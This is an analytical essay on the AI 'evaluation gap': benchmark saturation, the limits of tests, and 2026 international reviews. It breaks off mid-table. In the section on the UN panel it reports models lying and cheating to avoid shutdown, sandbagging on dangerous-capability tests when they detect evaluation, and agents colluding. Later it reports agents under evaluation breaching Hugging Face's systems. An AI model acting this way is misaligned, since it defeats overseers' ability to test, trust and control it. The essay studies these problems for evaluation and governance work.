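# The evaluation gap: evidence that AI capabilities outpace the means of testing and governing them

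## What the evaluation gap is

The evaluation gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference between what decision-makers need to know about an AI system and what they can learn from existing tests and institutions. The decision-makers are chiefly companies about to release a model and governments considering whether to regulate it. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Writers use the phrase for at least five different complaints: that tests stop being useful too quickly, that scores poorly predict how a model behaves in use, that nobody has published a test for some important harm, that developers test their own products, and that public bodies can do little with the results. Evidence for one complaint often does not support another.

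### Tests, scores and decisions

Apollo Research, an organisation that builds safety tests for frontier models, defines evaluations as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as write working code or answer chemistry questions. Many capability evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let testers compare models. A safety test measures whether a system would cause harm or help someone else cause it. Testers may look for a dangerous skill, a tendency to misbehave, or a weakness in the safeguards. Red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and search for failures, serves mainly to find such weaknesses. The categories overlap, because a test of hacking skill is both. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) treats capability evaluation as a core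 part of safety evaluation, but holds that testers must also gather evidence about the setting in which people use the system.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model evaluation as a procedure that takes in a model and produces a judgement, often by applying a metric such as accuracy to a chosen set of test data. Suppose a benchmark has 400 programming problems. The tester connects the model to a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and gives it the problems one by one. Each answer is marked by a program that runs the code, a human expert or another AI model. If 392 answers pass, the tester reports a score of 98%.

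Each of these steps involves a choice that can change the result. Suppose a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards once in fifty tries. A tester who allows one attempt will record a failure rate of about 2%. A tester who allows a hundred independent attempts, and counts the safeguard as broken if any of them succeeds, has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, of breaking it. Both figures are correct for the same model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, reports that organisations differ in their protocols, assumptions about the attacker, number of attempts allowed, judges and reporting conventions. It found no single safety protocol that covers several kinds of risk and that testers apply consistently across frontier models.

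According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies and governments rely partly on evaluations to make highly consequential decisions about release. Several developers have made if-then commitments, in which they promise to apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarised it in early 2026, required extra safeguards and security controls at a level called "High" and a halt to further development at "Critical" until the controls met a stricter standard. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

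The European Union's AI Act also relies on evaluation. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one with "systemic risk" if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities". When Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) appeared, the authorities had not yet specified those capabilities, and evaluators had to guess which tests would identify them.

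### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "evaluation gap" is older than its use in AI. In 2004 the Center for Global Development, a think tank, convened an Evaluation Gap Working Group to find out why rigorous studies of social programmes in poorer countries were so rare. The group's final report, *When Will We Ever Learn?*, followed in 2006. The Center observed that everyone wanted to pay for programmes that worked, but few people measured whether they did. The problem was partly method and partly incentive, because even where good methods existed, the people involved had reasons not to use them.

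Hutchinson and colleagues brought the phrase to machine learning in the plural, as "evaluation gaps". They read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 26 included error bars of any kind. The "gaps" of the title are between this narrow practice and the wider range of things a person choosing a model for a real application would want to know. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* also identifies several gaps: too few tests for some risks, too few studies of human interaction and wider effects, and missing tests for systems that handle images or sound as well as text.

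By November 2024 Apollo Research was using "the evals gap" to mean that there were too few good safety tests to support rigorous claims about safety. It reported a consensus among the developers, academics and government testers it had talked to that existing tests only spot-check each area of risk. It acknowledged that this was its own reading of those conversations, not the result of structured interviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing group included Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, used the phrase differently, to mean that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". This second meaning passed into policy writing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, takes it directly from the report.

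### Five senses

In the *pace* sense, there is an evaluation gap when the best models have saturated a test and no adequate replacement exists. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. An improvement that adds forty correct answers for a model scoring near the middle of a 400-problem benchmark may add only four for a model scoring near the top, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of four.

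Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a small model. They write a system's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the system's true quality, which nobody observes directly, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. B is a weighted sum over the test items of each item's power to discriminate. That power is greatest when the item's difficulty is close to the capability of the best current models, and it falls when the item is much too easy or much too hard. It also falls with contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the items stay fixed while capability rises, more and more of them become too easy, B shrinks and the noise term grows. The model is stylised. It has no maximum score, so it represents saturation as growing noise, whereas in practice scores bunch together under a ceiling.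 But it separates two troubles that are easy to confuse. A worn-out test has a low B. A misleading one has a large ξ, and may have had it since the day of publication.

In the *prediction* sense, the evaluation gap is that test scores do not predict performance in use. Bengio and colleagues write in their chapter on capabilities that tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, but in their summary they describe the gap as covering risk as well as utility. A score may overstate a model's usefulness and also understate its danger.

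Hutchinson and colleagues give the most careful account of what lies between a score and fitness for use. Anyone who treats accuracy as a proxy for fitness makes six assumptions:

1. Only the consequences of using the model matter, and not, for instance, how its makers obtained the data.
2. The setting reduces to a set of inputs and correct answers.
3. Once the model has made its prediction, the input has no further bearing on how good or bad the result is.
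4. Benefits and harms, to one person or to many, fit on a single numerical scale.
5. All errors of a given kind or size are equally bad.
6. The test data resemble the data that the model will meet in use.

Checking performance on unfamiliar data addresses the last assumption and possibly none of the others. A more realistic test set therefore helps, but it closes only part of the gap.

In the *coverage* sense, the evaluation gap means that an important property of a system has no published test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives an example. Studies had found that automated red-teaming uncovers more vulnerabilities than human red-teaming, at lower cost, on standard safety benchmarks, and some readers concluded that human testers were becoming dispensable. Gaikwad objects that a benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that developers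 fixed in advance, so no attacker working within the list, human or automated, will find a harm that is missing from it. In a current open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, Gaikwad found harms that appeared in response to non-English prompts and that English benchmarks missed. Because a developer may have a private test for a property that outsiders cannot test, this gap can exist for everyone except the developer.

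In the *independence* sense, the gap is that developers do most of the testing of their own models, and too little is done by third parties, meaning bodies that neither built the model nor belong to its developer. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls this the "assurance gap" and argues for a shift from self-assessment to external evaluation. Part of its case concerns coverage, since it argues that developers test against an imagined typical adult and so overlook the vulnerabilities of the young and the old. An outside body using the developers' own tests would overlook them too. Gaikwad connects the two senses more convincingly, arguing that evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers' will think of harms that the developers did not. Independence is separately valuable because it lets others check a result, whereas a government cannot tell from a developer's word whether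 a self-test is accurate, even when it is.

In the last sense, *public capacity*, the gap is that governments cannot run tests, interpret the results or act on them. Running tests takes staff, computing power and access to the model. Interpreting the results takes technical knowledge and information that developers often keep to themselves. Acting on them takes legal powers and enough time.

### Two hard cases

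Suppose a coding model scores 98% on a valid test, meaning one that measures what its makers claim it measures. A customer then uses the model, and it deletes files it was told to leave alone. This may be a gap in coverage rather than a failure of prediction. If the test measured coding skill, the score was correct but had no bearing on whether the model would follow instructions, and the company had no test for that.

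Suppose instead that the test did measure rule-keeping. A score of 98% then implies a violation in about one use in fifty, or 200 in 10,000, so a single deletion is unsurprising. The company's mistake was to read 98% as "safe", perhaps because it assumed that all violations are equally bad. There is a prediction gap only if the violation rate in use is well above 2%, which one incident cannot establish. An anecdote about a high-scoring model that misbehaved is therefore weak evidence of a prediction gap unless it comes with a violation rate.

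The other case is a regulator with perfect tests and no legal powers. Its tests separate the best models, predict their behaviour and cover every harm that matters, and its staff are independent of the developers, so there is no gap in four of the five senses. But the regulator cannot stop a company from releasing a model that failed. One could fairly object that this is not an *evaluation* gap, because the regulator knows everything it needs to know and lacks only authority. If the phrase covered only missing knowledge, it would exclude the power to act.

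Still, a practical reason to keep powers in the definition is that a public body without them seldom gets good tests. The United States is a partial example. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and an executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary testing framework. When testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a result it won't like can decline to take part, which leaves the regulator with less knowledge as well as less influence.

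### The general argument

Behind the separate complaints lies a common argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The capability of frontier models rises at a measurable rate.
2. The means of evaluating the models, and the capacity of public bodies to use evaluations, rise more slowly.
3. Sound decisions about release, safeguards and regulation depend on evaluation.
4. So companies and governments make these decisions in growing ignorance.

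For the first premise, Bengio and colleagues cite the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the data they had at the end of 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at 80% success had doubled about every seven months over recent years. The premise could be criticized as circular, because this rate comes from the kind of tests whose adequacy is in question.

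The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is supported more often by reasoning than by measurement. Apollo Research argues that a more capable model has more uses, so there is more behaviour to test. Testers could once examine most of what mattered with questions and answers, but a model that acts as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools, has to be tested on elaborate simulated work. Esposito and Zhang add that whoever builds a good benchmark will spend too little on it, because they capture only part of its value to society. Both arguments give reason to expect a lag but don't establish its size, and Apollo Research itself holds that money, people and time could close the gap.

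The word "depend" in the third premise is too strong if it means that no sound decision is possible without a good test. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger acted without knowing whether it was real, and their decision was quite possibly sound. Decision-makers can also learn from incident reports and from monitoring after release.

Testers can learn more about the best models and still know a smaller share of what is worth knowing. If there were 100 things worth knowing and testers knew 60 of them, and a few years later there were 400 and testers knew 120, their knowledge would have doubled while the known share fell from 60% to 30%. "Growing ignorance" is accurate only as a description of the share. The share is probably what matters to a government facing the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is in and waiting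 until it may be too late. But the argument does not show that testing has made no progress.

### What "outpace" can mean

Capability is measured in scores or task lengths, testing capacity in staff, budgets and numbers of tests, and law in statutes. These units can't be converted into one another, so the claim that capability grows faster than governance is, taken literally, neither true nor false. Apollo Research uses a single unit when it compares the evals that rigorous safety claims would require with the evals available, but it doesn't count either. Three pairs of durations can be compared directly because they share a unit.

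One pair to compare is how long a test stays useful and how long it takes to build another. Esposito and Zhang report that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks from 2019, within eighteen months of its release. Apollo Research estimated in 2024 that a single suite of high-quality evals can take a small team several months of full-time work. On these two figures alone, test-builders could keep up if they started early and had the money, and several teams working in parallel could do better still. But the figures come from different years and different kinds of test, and may no longer hold. Esposito and Zhang expect replacements to grow steadily more expensive, because useful items must sit near the limit of what the best models can do and few people can write them. They assume a steep rise in cost in their model, and support the assumption with data on the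 price of expert labour.

The evaluation gap also includes a mismatch between how often developers release models and how long it takes to test them. If testing takes longer than the interval between releases, the results arrive after users have moved on to a successor. Most of the work usually goes into developing a test, and Apollo Research estimates that running it takes perhaps a tenth of the total effort. Short testing periods can also miss weaknesses. Apollo Research noted that users had found ways around the safeguards of almost every recent model within hours or days of release, although developers had presumably searched for such ways beforehand. Developers largely control the release interval, unlike how long a test remains useful, so a company that runs out of time for testing has partly chosen to.

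The widest mismatch is between the pace of legislation and the pace of new models. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, a law that took two years to pass would apply to models able to complete tasks about eleven times as long as models could when it was drafted. How much this matters depends on what the law says. Some rules use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need stricter risk management, and these rules became less effective when developers learned to improve models by spending more computing power at the time of use. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to suitable tools and benchmarks, which makes it easier to adapt to such a change but leaves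 evaluators unsure which tests it calls for.

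## What the international reviews report

Three large reviews published in 2026 make this argument most fully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, the annual AI Index of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in April, and the first report of a new United Nations scientific panel in July. All three describe AI capability as outpacing the means of testing or managing it, though with different degrees of confidence. They share enough people, data and references that their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

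### Who writes them, and how

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the series of safety reports. More than thirty people wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, who has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues kept full discretion over the text, including which comments to adopt. They narrowed the scope to risks that arise with the most capable systems, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. If the 2026 edition has little on tests for bias, the reason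 is this narrower scope, not a finding that such tests are adequate.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is in effect a statistical yearbook, now in its ninth edition. Staff researchers compile figures from suppliers such as LinkedIn, McKinsey and Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI models) and publish the raw data. Outside specialists contribute data, analysis and comment to particular chapters. Raymond Perrault and Yolanda Gil lead its eighteen-member steering committee.

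The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026, according to the United Nations, it appointed the 40 candidates the Secretary-General had recommended. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July.

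The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had about three months for its work after its members first met in March. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research on non-military AI. The members present the text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse on every point, and they leave wider consultation with outside experts for later. The short schedule shows in small errors. For example, a passage on how countries measure their AI capacity cites the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, presumably because the reference numbering slipped.

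### What each review claims

The safety report is the most cautiously worded. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable safety testing before release has become harder since their 2025 edition, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities "could" therefore go undetected. The comparison is with earlier testing, not with the growth of capabilities. They think progress in capabilities between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at recent rates, or accelerate sharply. If it slows or plateaus, testers might catch up without doing anything new. On governance, they report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that a few jurisdictions began to turn some of these practices into law, though most remain voluntary.

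Stanford HAI describes a different, wider gap, "between what AI can do and how prepared we are to manage it". It includes governance frameworks and evaluation methods, but also education systems and the data needed to track AI's effects. One of the Index's examples, that only half of American middle and high schools have a policy on AI, falls under none of the five senses of the evaluation gap. Perrault and Gil come closer to those senses in their joint message, where they write that benchmarks are saturating, frontier developers disclose less, and independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

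The reviews also report that the evidence is mixed. In 2025 the first prohibitions of the European Union's AI Act took effect, and Japan, South Korea and Italy passed national AI laws, while the United States moved towards deregulation. The US example makes it harder to judge whether governments are keeping up by counting laws, because a government that decides not to regulate, even if wrongly, has not necessarily fallen behind.

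The UN panel makes the strongest claim. Its report states in the heading of section 2.1 that AI capabilities "are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". The publicity goes further. The panel's web page for the report gives as its central warning that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with capabilities, and in the launch statement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio said that capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Yet section 2.1 concludes that the evidence dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable", which would be false if "cannot" meant that no effort would suffice. The warning is better read as a description of present safeguards at present levels of effort, which is also what most of the underlying text supports.

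### The UN panel's six challenges

Section 2.1 is the most systematic list of difficulties in any of the three reviews. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets out six challenges for anyone who wants to assess an AI system:

1. *Unequal information.* Developers can see inside their systems and design most of the safety tests for them. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft undergo standard, independent assessment. Without an equivalent for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers.
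2. *Memorised answers.* Contamination can inflate a model's score on a public test, so test-makers increasingly keep their questions private.
3. *Tests that are too easy.* The best models have saturated a growing number of benchmarks.
4. *Deception.* AI systems sometimes systematically mislead people, or other systems, about their knowledge, plans or capabilities. The panel points to models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down.
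5. *Evaluation awareness.* A model may be able to tell that it is in a test. If it can also deceive, it could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, either on a person's instructions or of its own accord.
6. *Agents.* Agents can work for long periods without direct supervision, and methods that take account of their capacity for independent action, and of their effects on their surroundings, are underdeveloped. Several agents together may also fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude.

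The panel then describes three responses. One is to replace fixed lists of questions with dynamic, execution-based tests, in which a model carries out a task in a working environment. These tests stay difficult for longer and resemble real use more closely, but they cost more to build, and few organisations have invested enough to do so.

Another response is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Testers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before it answers, but this helps only if the steps are legible and reflect how the model reached its answer. They can also train a separate program, called a classifier, on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it works. The classifier might estimate whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a classifier for a closed model only if the developer gives them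 deeper access than usual.

The remaining response is to keep measuring AI systems after release, through anonymised usage records, incident reports and user-reported outcomes. No common standard exists for analysing usage records without invading privacy, and developers of downloadable models often cannot see how people use them. Providers of high-risk systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain public databases of incidents.

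The panel's three responses cover the challenges unevenly. Better tests help with memorised answers and with questions that are too easy. Interpretability is aimed at deception and evaluation awareness, and monitoring may catch what the tests missed. The panel lists no remedy for unequal information, which also limits interpretability and monitoring because developers hold the activations and most of the usage records. It may have omitted one because its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, and almost any remedy would be a policy.

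A larger problem is that the heading's "faster than" compares two rates, but none of the six challenges gives a rate for measurement. They are reasons why testing is hard, and all six could hold even if testers were slowly catching up. In section 3.7 the panel repeats that capabilities are increasing faster than the ability to measure them, citing only *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which argues for building a new discipline. Some of the other citations are old for a claim about present systems. The panel cites a 2023 work for its statement that methods for assessing agents are underdeveloped, and a 2015 paper for its similar statement that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. These statements may still be true, but the references cannot show it because they were written before the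 systems in question existed.

In Section 3.7, the panel holds that testers must examine the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users, and not the model alone. It also argues that testing a single agent cannot reveal risks that arise only when many interact. If so, a regulator could have excellent test results for every agent on the market and still know little about what happens when they interact, and no improvement to the existing tests would close that gap.

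The "or govern" half of the heading has less support. In section 3.7 the panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding law to voluntary codes, and calls them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and insufficient. But section 4.1 lists the effectiveness of these instruments among the questions on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The two passages are hard to reconcile, because without good evidence on whether the instruments work, the panel cannot confidently call them insufficient. It can claim only that hardly anyone has measured their effects. This is also an evaluation gap, but it concerns policies, much like the gap in social programmes that the Center for Global Development's working group reported on in 2006.

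### Support for the five senses

The reviews support the pace sense of the evaluation gap more strongly than the other four. Stanford HAI's AI Index, the only review that exists mainly to collect data, tracks benchmark scores from year to year. The UN panel cites a 2026 systematic study of benchmark saturation and Epoch AI's record of top scores.

For the prediction sense, as defined in the safety report, the reviews offer more explanations than measurements. Memorised answers and evaluation awareness explain how a score could mislead, but not how often or by how much. The AI Index includes one relevant count, from a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half of the studies relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. These figures show that researchers seldom check performance under real conditions, but not what such checks would find.

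Stanford HAI finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks, which test for properties such as safety and fairness, is patchy. This is evidence of a gap in what outsiders know, but it doesn't show that tests are missing, because a developer can skip an existing test or run it without publishing the result. The UN panel describes a clearer case of missing tests. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the infrastructure for evaluating AI reflects only a small fraction of them.

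Both later reviews support the view that there is a gap in independent evaluation. The AI Index reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, since their developers increasingly withhold training code, the size of the training data and the number of parameters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that companies now restrict the release of models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set these thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The panel again makes the strongest claim about public capacity, stating that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

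The reviews rely largely on test scores to show that capability is rising, yet they also warn that these scores are unreliable. The UN panel prints a chart of steeply rising benchmark scores on the page before it lists the reasons to distrust them. These scores can err in either direction. Memorised answers inflate scores and make progress look faster than it was. Saturation hides progress at the top of the scale, and a model that underperforms on purpose hides it at any level. Without knowing the size of each error, one cannot tell whether the reviews overstate or understate the growth of capability.

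### Three reviews, fewer than three findings

The three international reviews share contributors, which is a reason for caution in treating their agreement as three independent confirmations. Bengio chairs one review and co-chairs another. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were also senior advisers to the safety report. Nestor Maslej was a core writer of the safety report and contributed to several chapters of the AI Index. Rishi Bommasani belonged to the safety report's writing group and contributed to the Index's chapter on responsible AI. Perrault and another member of the Index committee, James Manyika, informally reviewed the safety report. The name Vipin Kumar appears on both the Index committee and the UN panel, and may refer to the same person.

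The references overlap as well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites only the safety report for unequal information, the first of its six challenges. It also cites the safety report for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that governance instruments are insufficient. Its bibliography lists each of the other two reviews twice, the safety report as numbers 10 and 21 and the AI Index as numbers 18 and 39, so the number of entries overstates the number of sources.

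The reviews also share data sources. Epoch AI supplied figures to Stanford, the UN panel took its chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, and an Epoch AI researcher helped write the safety report. The UN panel and Bengio and colleagues both rely on the time horizon to show how quickly agents improve. If that measurement were badly wrong, both would be wrong about the rate of improvement.

Three reviews that report a gap are weaker evidence if two of them only repeat the third. Suppose a review is four times as likely to report a gap when one exists as when none does. For a reader who starts at even odds, three reviews that reached the conclusion separately would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If two of the reviews only repeated what the other had found, the odds would be 4 to 1, or 80%. The figure of four is invented. The real case lies between these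 extremes, because the AI Index has its own data and the UN panel read many works besides the other reviews, but a reader who treats the three reviews as independent is still overconfident.

Members of the UN panel could reply that none of this is a fault. Their mandate is to synthesise existing research, and a good synthesis has to include the two most relevant reviews. Citing a claim is also different from copying it. Forty scientists from all five UN regions, including China, Russia and the United States, had to find the text broadly acceptable, and they did not accept every popular claim. In section 4.1 they decline to say whether AI's effect on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies, or what its overall effect on jobs will be.

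The agreement among the reviews shows governments that people with different backgrounds who read the literature tend to accept that there is a gap, but it does not add a measurement. At the launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the panel's findings on the unequal spread of AI's benefits were "independently verified". A panel that reads for three months can check whether studies support a claim, but it cannot repeat the measurements. Judging the size of the gap requires counting the studies that the reviews rely on.

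Several members of the AI Index's steering committee have ties to AI companies. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and others hold posts at Google, Salesforce and AI21 Labs. The UN panel lists its members' countries but not their employers. The committee's ties evidently did not keep out conclusions unwelcome to industry, since Stanford HAI published the findings that companies disclose less and that independent tests do not always confirm their results. The ties are still a reason to look harder at findings that companies would be expected to welcome, such as the finding that capability is accelerating. People who test models for a living also have an interest in concluding that more testing is needed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, helped run the safety report's secretariat.

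Since July the UN panel has added evidence from a real event. Over the summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announces the panel's first thematic brief, draws on this breach and concludes that safeguards "are not advancing at the pace of capabilities". The breach is evidence that depends less on the earlier literature than another review would. But it is one event, and the panel's "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which could have happened at any pace of progress.

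### What a composite index can show

Another way to look for a lag is to score countries. A composite index puts several indicators on a common scale and combines them into one number for each country:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is an indicator, each w is the weight that the makers give it, and the weights add up to 1. Stanford HAI maintains a Global AI Vibrancy Tool that compares the AI ecosystems of 36 countries, and plans to update it by the end of 2026. The UN panel refers to two others, the OECD.AI Index of 2026 and the 2025 edition of the AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE Index).

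An index that adds capability and governance scores together is badly suited to showing a lag between them. For example, a country might score 40 out of 100 on both, then a few years later score 80 on capability and 50 on governance. If capability has weight w and governance has weight 1 − w, the overall score rises by 40w + 10(1 − w), or 10 + 30w. The country therefore appears to have improved whatever the weight, although the gap between its two scores has grown from 0 to 30 points.

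The weights determine which country ranks higher. This country scores 80 on capability and 50 on governance, while a neighbour scores 55 and 70. With equal weights, the first country leads by 65 to 62.5. If capability counts for only 30%, the neighbour leads by 65.5 to 59. The first country leads only when the weight on capability is above four ninths, and the data provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

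Subtracting governance from capability without weights gives a result that depends on the scale. If the makers had awarded full marks on governance for half as many trained inspectors, the first country's governance score would rise from 50 to 100, and its 30-point lag would become a 20-point lead. Scales that rate each country against the year's best performer also hide any lag that affects every country equally. If the leading government could test 20 of the 40 important models released in one year and 20 of 80 in the next, it would score 100 both times.

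The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI criticises standard measures of capacity for counting inputs, such as investments, training programmes and institutions. On such a measure, a government that opens a testing institute gains points before the institute has tested anything. Such an index can still show which countries have an institute, a budget or a law, and how they compare with their neighbours. To learn whether testing keeps up with the models, one would have to break the index into its components and compare, for instance, the number of models the institute examined with the number developers released.

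## How quickly tests stop being useful

Pace is the easiest of the five senses of the evaluation gap to measure, because anyone can date a test's release and the later score that leaves little room for improvement. It is harder to say how much we can still learn from a near-perfect score, and whether replacement tests arrive in time.

### The information in a near-perfect score

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, solved 42 of the 43 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, an extremely hard mathematics test that Epoch AI maintains. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI rounded the score to 98% and called the test saturated.

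Suppose the 43 problems are a random sample from a large supply of similar ones. What share of that supply would Astra solve? The Wilson interval is a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, and it behaves well near 0% and 100%:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score, n is the number of problems, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 42/43 the interval runs from about 88% to 99.6%. At the lower end the model fails one problem in eight, at the upper end about one in 240. Models whose failure rates differ almost thirtyfold could therefore both plausibly get 42 right. A rival would have to miss eight problems, for a score of 81%, before Fisher's exact test put the difference beyond the usual 5% threshold for chance. (Someone who wants to know only whether Astra can solve these particular 43 problems needs no interval at all.)

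Statisticians often express ability as the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, the information in a test of n equally hard problems, each solved with probability p, is n × p(1 − p). For 43 problems, it is 10.75 at a score of 50% and 0.98 at Astra's score of 42/43. The test would need about eleven times as many problems to be as informative about Astra as about a model that solves half of them. Doubling the odds of success would add about seven correct answers to that model's score but only about half an answer to Astra's.

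The formula is symmetrical, so a test on which the best model scores 2% is as uninformative as one on which it scores 98%. Test-makers can make a test last longer by making it very hard, but at first it will hardly distinguish between models.

### Sixty benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count of saturated tests. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard and that appeared in at least five reports. They then added benchmarks from the research literature to categories that had too few, such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the resulting 60 benchmarks.

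Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as the loss of reliable discrimination among the top models, with scores near the ceiling. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and S = exp(−R²)

where SE is the standard error of the difference. S approaches 1 when the top five scores bunch together within the noise. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. Fourteen reached 0.9.

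The figure of 29 depends on a technical choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of test items, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For example, if the best model scores 98% and the fifth best 95% on a hypothetical benchmark of 400 problems, the benchmark's index is 0.76, which is high. Using the full 400 in the formula lowers the index to 0.005, which is very low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items across their sample, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count.

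The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a test would look equally saturated whether five models clustered at 40% or at 98%. Akhtar and colleagues call the 40% case stagnation and acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Some of the 29 tests may therefore be too hard or too noisy rather than too easy.

A benchmark's age and its number of test items predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is modest and not statistically significant by itself. The figure for newer benchmarks is more troubling, because it means that many were saturated within two years. The link with size partly follows from how saturation is measured, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower saturation index for the same scores. Making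 tests longer is still useful, because a longer test can detect finer differences.

Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers fared about as well as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49. Expert-written tests did better than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as one that was still useful. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the series, has since verified scores of about 98% on the first version.

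They also reject the hypothesis that private test sets last longer, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to justify rejecting it. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the saturated share of all private benchmarks would run from 15% to 85%.

### Dated lifetimes

A snapshot of 60 benchmarks cannot show how quickly any one of them wore out. For that one needs scores with dates.

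| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4%, early 2025 | 44.7%, April 2026 | about 15 months |

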